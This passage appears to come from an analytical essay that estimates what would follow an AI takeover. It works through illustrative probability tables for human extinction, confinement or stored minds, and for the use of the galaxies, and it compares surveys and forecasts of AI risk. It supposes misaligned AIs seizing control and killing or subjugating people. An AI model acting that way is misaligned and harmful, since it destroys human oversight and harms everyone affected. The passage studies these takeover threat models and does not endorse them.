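The table gives rough chances for a single AI. The first column of chances is for futures in which conscious minds use at least 1% of all resources. The next is for those in which these minds also have mostly good lives, and the last is for those that also have a great deal of variety and real relationships.

| Hypothesis | Probability given takeover | Many conscious minds | Mostly good lives | Variety and relationships too |
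|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple alien goal | 18% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Many strange goals | 25% | 20% | 15% | 6% |
| Distorted human goals | 33% | 45% | 33% | 12% |
| Reward or its proxies | 23% | 10% | 7% | 1% |

Distorted human goals have the highest figures because they are the most likely to require minds, whether as companions, admirers or subjects. Their figures fall sharply in the last column because an optimiser whose goal is to have admirers does not need to give them friends. Weighting each row by its probability gives about a 23% chance of many conscious minds, a 16% chance of mostly good lives, and a 6% chance of a future that would also satisfy someone who values variety and relationships. If AIs usually removed anything like feelings from the minds they made, the 45% might fall to 25%, and the 23% total to about 16%.

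If two independent AIs split the galaxies evenly and each has a 16% chance of creating good lives, the chance that at least one does is about 29%. But each controls only half as many galaxies as a single AI would, so the split has no expected benefit for someone who adds up value across the whole universe. It has the greatest benefit for people who think a few good galaxies would already achieve most of what matters.

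These chances of a good future don't measure how close it would come to the best possible one. A hedonist might think the futures with mostly good lives would on average be a quarter as good as a universe designed for pleasure. The expected value from those futures would then be about 4% of the best possible, compared with Greenblatt's 11%.

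## Combining the judgements and comparing published estimates

This section combines the earlier estimates in two tables, one for the people alive at the time of the takeover and one for the rest of the reachable universe. Every number is illustrative and based on the rough judgements made so far. A reader who rejects one of those judgements can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### What happens to people

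Allowing for rival AIs, about 42% of takeovers end in human extinction. Humans survive in some form in the other 58%, which the remaining rows split according to the mix of lives those humans lead a century later.

| Humanity a century after takeover | Illustrative inputs | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 42% | 42% |
| Confined | 58% × 35% | 20% |
| Comfortable but without a say | 58% × 25% | 15% |
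| Stored | 58% × 20% | 12% |
| Altered or replaced | 58% × 15% | 9% |
| In forced or managed labour | 58% × 5% | 3% |

The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding. The 42% is partly based on Redwood Research's definition of death, which covers some of the worlds in the "altered" row, so the rows also overlap a little. The definition of survival matters much more. A reader who thinks neither a stored mind nor a remade human is a living person would put the chance that humanity is gone at a little over 60%.

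The table classifies whole worlds, so a world counts as "comfortable" even if most people died during the takeover. Expected deaths are about 70% of the population, so any particular person has only about a 30% chance of surviving, although humanity has a 58% chance.

### What happens to the galaxies

The second table combines the estimates of suffering with estimates of how many conscious minds there would be and how well they would live. It assumes a single AI. If rival AIs divided space, several of these outcomes could coexist.

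| Main use of cosmic resources | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no conscious minds, and little suffering | 68% |
| Almost no conscious minds, but enough suffering to be worse than an empty universe | 9% |
| Many conscious minds, mostly with bad lives | 2% |
| Many conscious minds, with mixed or neutral lives | 5% |
| Many conscious minds, with good but monotonous lives | 10% |
| Many conscious minds, with good and varied lives | 6% |

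The first table does not determine these figures, because whether an AI spares or kills everyone on Earth does not settle what happens to the rest of the universe. But the AI's goals affect both outcomes. An AI with distorted human goals is more likely than a squiggle maximiser both to spare people and to create minds with good lives.

Given the earlier judgements about each kind of goal, the chance that the AI fills much of the universe with mostly good lives is about 23% if it has its own motive to spare people, and 13% if it doesn't. These figures assume that, for any given kind of goal, whether the AI wants to spare people has no bearing on whether it creates good lives elsewhere. So survivors on a well-kept reservation would have some reason for hope about the galaxies, but they should still expect most of them to be worthless.

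### Whether the total is better than nothing

To find the expected value of a takeover, set the best possible future at 1 and an empty universe at 0, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results. A simple version has three outcomes. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a valueless future, a 25% chance of a slightly valuable one worth 0.1, and a 5% chance of one worse than nothing, at −0.5. These inputs are again illustrations. The expected value is

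0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0

which makes a takeover exactly as good as an empty universe. The next table halves and doubles the 5%, and adjusts the chance of a valueless future to match.

| Worse than nothing | Valueless | Slightly valuable | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 72.5% | 25% | +0.0125 |
| 5% | 70% | 25% | 0 |
| 10% | 65% | 25% | −0.025 |

The sign therefore depends on whether the chance of a terrible future is 2.5% or 10%, and nobody has good enough evidence to tell which. The 70% chance of squiggles adds nothing to the total, even though it is the largest probability. If someone were 98% sure of squiggles, the sign would still depend on the other 2%.

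The −0.5 is also much harsher than the values in the earlier estimate for most futures that contain suffering. There, a future containing minds with bad lives was worth about −0.001, and only the worst possible future, with a 0.05% chance, was worth −1. Together these futures subtract about 0.0005 from the expected value. On a hedonist view, futures with mostly good lives add about 0.04, so the total is positive for anyone who gives suffering less than about 76 times the weight of happiness.

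The size of that margin depends almost entirely on putting the chance of the worst future at 0.05%. If the chance were 0.5%, the total would turn negative at a weight of only about eight.

Whether a takeover's value is positive or negative matters less when deciding whether to prevent one, because the alternative is usually human control. If human control keeps two thirds of the best possible value, as Greenblatt guesses, a takeover loses between 0.65 and 0.69 in all three rows of the table. The sign matters when the alternative is an empty universe, such as when comparing a takeover with a pandemic that killed everyone and left no machines behind.

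### Forecasts that assume a takeover

Few published forecasts assume an AI takeover and estimate what would follow. Among the estimates of human deaths, Redwood Research's 25% chance of extinction is the most fully explained, and Levin's figures imply a much grimmer result. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* gave a 50% chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two in three chance that in that case it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. The commenter later added that mass death and extinction both now seemed notably less likely.

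The closest match for cosmic resources is the exercise in which Soares and Bensinger sorted futures into seven bins. Soares expects a misaligned AI to lead to Unconscious Meh by default, and he thinks the bins at either end are unlikely because the AI's values would overlap too little with human values. He calls his numbers rough and unstable, and says they don't come from a model.

Soares is far more hopeful about a humanity that never builds superintelligence and never loses control to aliens. His odds for that case, from Strong Utopia down to Weak Dystopia, are 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1, which gives the two utopias a combined chance of about 82%. Those odds are for a world without an AI takeover, so they don't apply to the aftermath of one.

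The estimates in the second table above are less pessimistic than Soares's, mainly because they put a third of the probability on distorted human goals and a higher chance on AIs creating conscious minds. Someone who shared his views on both points would move most of the probability in the bottom three rows to the top row.

### What surveys of researchers measure

Surveys have many more respondents, but their questions are different. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then judged how good or bad the overall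 impact on humanity would be in the long run by dividing 100% among five answers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the results from the 2,704 who replied.

| Long-run impact on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good overall | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad overall | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

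The medians add up to only 75%, because the middle answer in each row can come from a different person. The means add up to 100%, so they can serve as one person's forecast, unlike the medians.

These answers cover worlds in which AI stays obedient as well as worlds in which it takes over, and much of the optimism presumably comes from the former. The question is also about the impact on humanity, so a respondent who expected machines to replace people and build a splendid civilisation could reasonably answer "extremely bad". The survey therefore has little bearing on the table about galaxies.

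The survey also included questions about extinction, and each respondent saw at most one of them. The most general asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The analysis covered 1,580 researchers. About 10% of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

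Dividing such a figure by the chance of a takeover doesn't give the chance of disaster given a takeover, because a permanent takeover is itself a severe disempowerment of the human species. It therefore counts as the event in the question whether people die or live comfortably for a million years. The question can help to estimate how likely a takeover is, but answers to it can't be used to distinguish between the rows of either table.

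A survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) comes closer, because it asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers what kind of disaster to expect. The 75 who replied in August 2020 had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios". Three of the five involved misaligned AI taking control of the future, and the other two were war and deliberate misuse. According to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%.

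Respondents to that survey estimated how likely a takeover is given a catastrophe, but predicting the aftermath requires estimating how likely each outcome is given a takeover. The definition of catastrophe also included worlds in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls far short of its potential. The respondents also disagreed a great deal. Each of the five scenarios received a probability of 70% or more from at least one person, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The similar medians, all between 10% and 12.5%, therefore don't show a consensus that the scenarios are equally likely. Respondents rated their own confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

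The polls that most clearly separate death from loss of power had very few voters. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which ran on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, asked for the mildest outcome that voters would still call doom. The options ranged from a suffering catastrophe to a future in which humans stay in control and every group becomes much better off, but inequality grows. Options in between included an AI that keeps a thousand people on a space station forever and a bloodless takeover after which human welfare rises quickly. About 80% of the 21 voters did not count disempowerment as doom. Other questions asked for the chance of mass loss of life, and of disempowerment without it, given artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). The median was 15% for each. Twelve people answered the question about mass loss of life, and the last few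 questions had five to seven answers each.

The polls' organiser gave a 15% chance of mass death and a 60% chance of bloodless disempowerment, so the organiser's probability of doom is 15% if doom means only mass death and 75% if it also includes disempowerment.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from audience members who were asked a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event. People who attend an event about AI risk are hardly a random sample, but researchers who choose to answer a survey about AI's future may not be either. Answers from language models vary far less. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the median answer from 241 models was 10%, and nine in ten answers were between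 3.5% and 15.8%. This is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much the same text, so their answers are not independent.

### Equal numbers with different meanings

Several recent reports use the figure of 10%, but almost every one uses it for something different. In the newest AI Impacts survey, it is the median estimate of the chance that AI ever causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel's definition of a catastrophe included a million deaths or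 $100 billion in losses, so an event could qualify without threatening humanity's survival or its control of the world.

Unconditional estimates like Hubinger's cannot go straight into a table that assumes a takeover. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI could cause extinction only after a takeover. Then

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover)

If 42% of takeovers end in extinction, a 10% chance of extinction requires a 24% chance of takeover. If the share is 25%, as Redwood Research estimates, it requires a 40% chance. So two people can agree on Hubinger's 10% while disagreeing about both how likely takeover is and how often it would end in extinction.

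Higher personal estimates raise the same problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who puts the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a time limit. Under the same assumption, his estimate is incompatible with a 42% chance of extinction after a takeover, even if a takeover is certain. Irving must expect takeovers to be deadlier than that, or expect AI to kill everyone in some other way, such as through deliberate misuse. The same source reports a 70% estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which covers only three years but assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An average of the three figures would not estimate any clearly defined risk.

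Another common mistake is to treat extinction as proof that the universe would be worthless. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records two speakers reasoning that AI could wipe out all intelligent life, that this would remove all consciousness from the world, and that a world without consciousness has no value. The conclusion follows only if the AI is not conscious and never creates anything that is. In the illustrative figures above, conscious minds use a substantial share of cosmic resources in 23% of takeovers, including some in which everyone alive today dies. The reverse mistake is to conclude that most of the future's value is safe because an AI might spare Earth.

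### Multiplying steps and telling stories

Multiplying average probabilities can give the wrong answer if the steps depend on the same thing. For example, averaged across all kinds of goal, the chance that an AI has its own motive to spare people is about 36%, and the chance that it fills much of the universe with good lives is about 16%. Multiplying these averages gives about a 6% chance of both. The correct figure is 8.4%, found by working out the product separately for each kind of goal and then adding up. It is higher because distorted human goals make both more likely.

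The error can be much larger when the steps are very uncertain. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 90%. The average for each step is 45.5%, so if the steps are independent, the average chance of disaster is about 21%. Yet the chance is below 1% in three of the four possible combinations. If both steps depend on one unknown fact, so that both probabilities are high or both are low, the average chance rises to about 41%.

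Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* combines uncertain steps like these into an estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates argues that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That describes the uncertainty fairly, but calculating expected value still requires the average. In the two-step example, someone who planned around the most likely case would ignore a one in four chance that disaster was 81% likely.

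People can overestimate the probability of an outcome when it is described in detail. A story with ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only about an 11% chance of being entirely true. The corgi-like office workers in *AI 2027* are so easy to picture that readers can forget how many other things an AI that craved approval might build.

In the AI Impacts survey, the general question about extinction or disempowerment had a median answer of 5%, but a version that asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI had a median of 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, which might account for the gap, but the same gap appeared in 2022. A plausible explanation is that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite research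 in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. The graduates gave much lower answers if they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

Scenarios that nobody has described get too little weight for the same reason. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, "other scenarios" had a median of 20%, higher than any of the five famous ones, and most of the alternatives that respondents described had no public write-up. The tables in this section have no row for unknown scenarios. A reader could add one by taking a fifth of the probability from every other row. The chance of extinction in the first table would then fall from 42% to about 34%, plus the probability of unknown scenarios that also kill everyone.
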